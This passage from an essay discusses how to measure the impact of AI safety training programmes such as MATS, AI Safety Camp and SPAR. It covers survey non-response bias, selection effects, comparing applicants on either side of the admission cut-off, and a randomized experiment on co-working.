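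MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort at the start what they would have done without the programme. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% would have done alignment research with one. Some of the cohort's later careers in AI safety would therefore have happened without MATS, though perhaps more slowly.

Surveys add a second round of selection, because successful alumni may be more willing to reply. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni had responded. The share of all alumni working on it could therefore range from 36%, if none of the others did, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. Arb did a similar calculation for AI Safety Camp. Four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment research, which is 17% of those who replied but 1.6%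 of all 249 alumni.

### Comparisons that avoid the problem

A funder can still compare what programmes cost per participant, how long they last and whether people with jobs can attend, because selection doesn't distort these measures. It does distort the cost per successful alumnus, which looks lower when a programme attracts strong applicants.

Comparing people before and after a programme, as Arb did, controls for constant differences in talent but not for changes that were already under way. People tend to apply to an AI safety programme when they have just become interested in AI safety, so some would have published their first paper on it soon afterwards even without the programme.

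Thomas-Walters's proposal to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off is much better. MATS could do this with lists it already has, since each mentor or group of mentors ranks its own applicants. The last person to receive an offer and the first on the waiting list should be nearly equal in ability. With about 90 people in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some outcome from 30% to 50%. MATS has around 100 mentors per cohort, so it might get close to that number in a single year, or in two if many mentors share a list. Some people on the waiting list would get a place elsewhere, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

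Even that comparison would show only whether MATS helps, not whether the shared office does. To test the office, a programme would have to admit people first and then randomly assign where they work. Many fellows would refuse this, but a smaller version is practical. SPAR could invite a random half of its 130 or so teams to spend one week together, then check six months later which teams were still collaborating. With 65 teams in each half, the experiment would probably detect a rise from 30% to 54% in the share still collaborating, but could easily miss a smaller benefit. The results would apply directly to cross-disciplinary work if organisers chose teams that each included a domain expert and an engineer.
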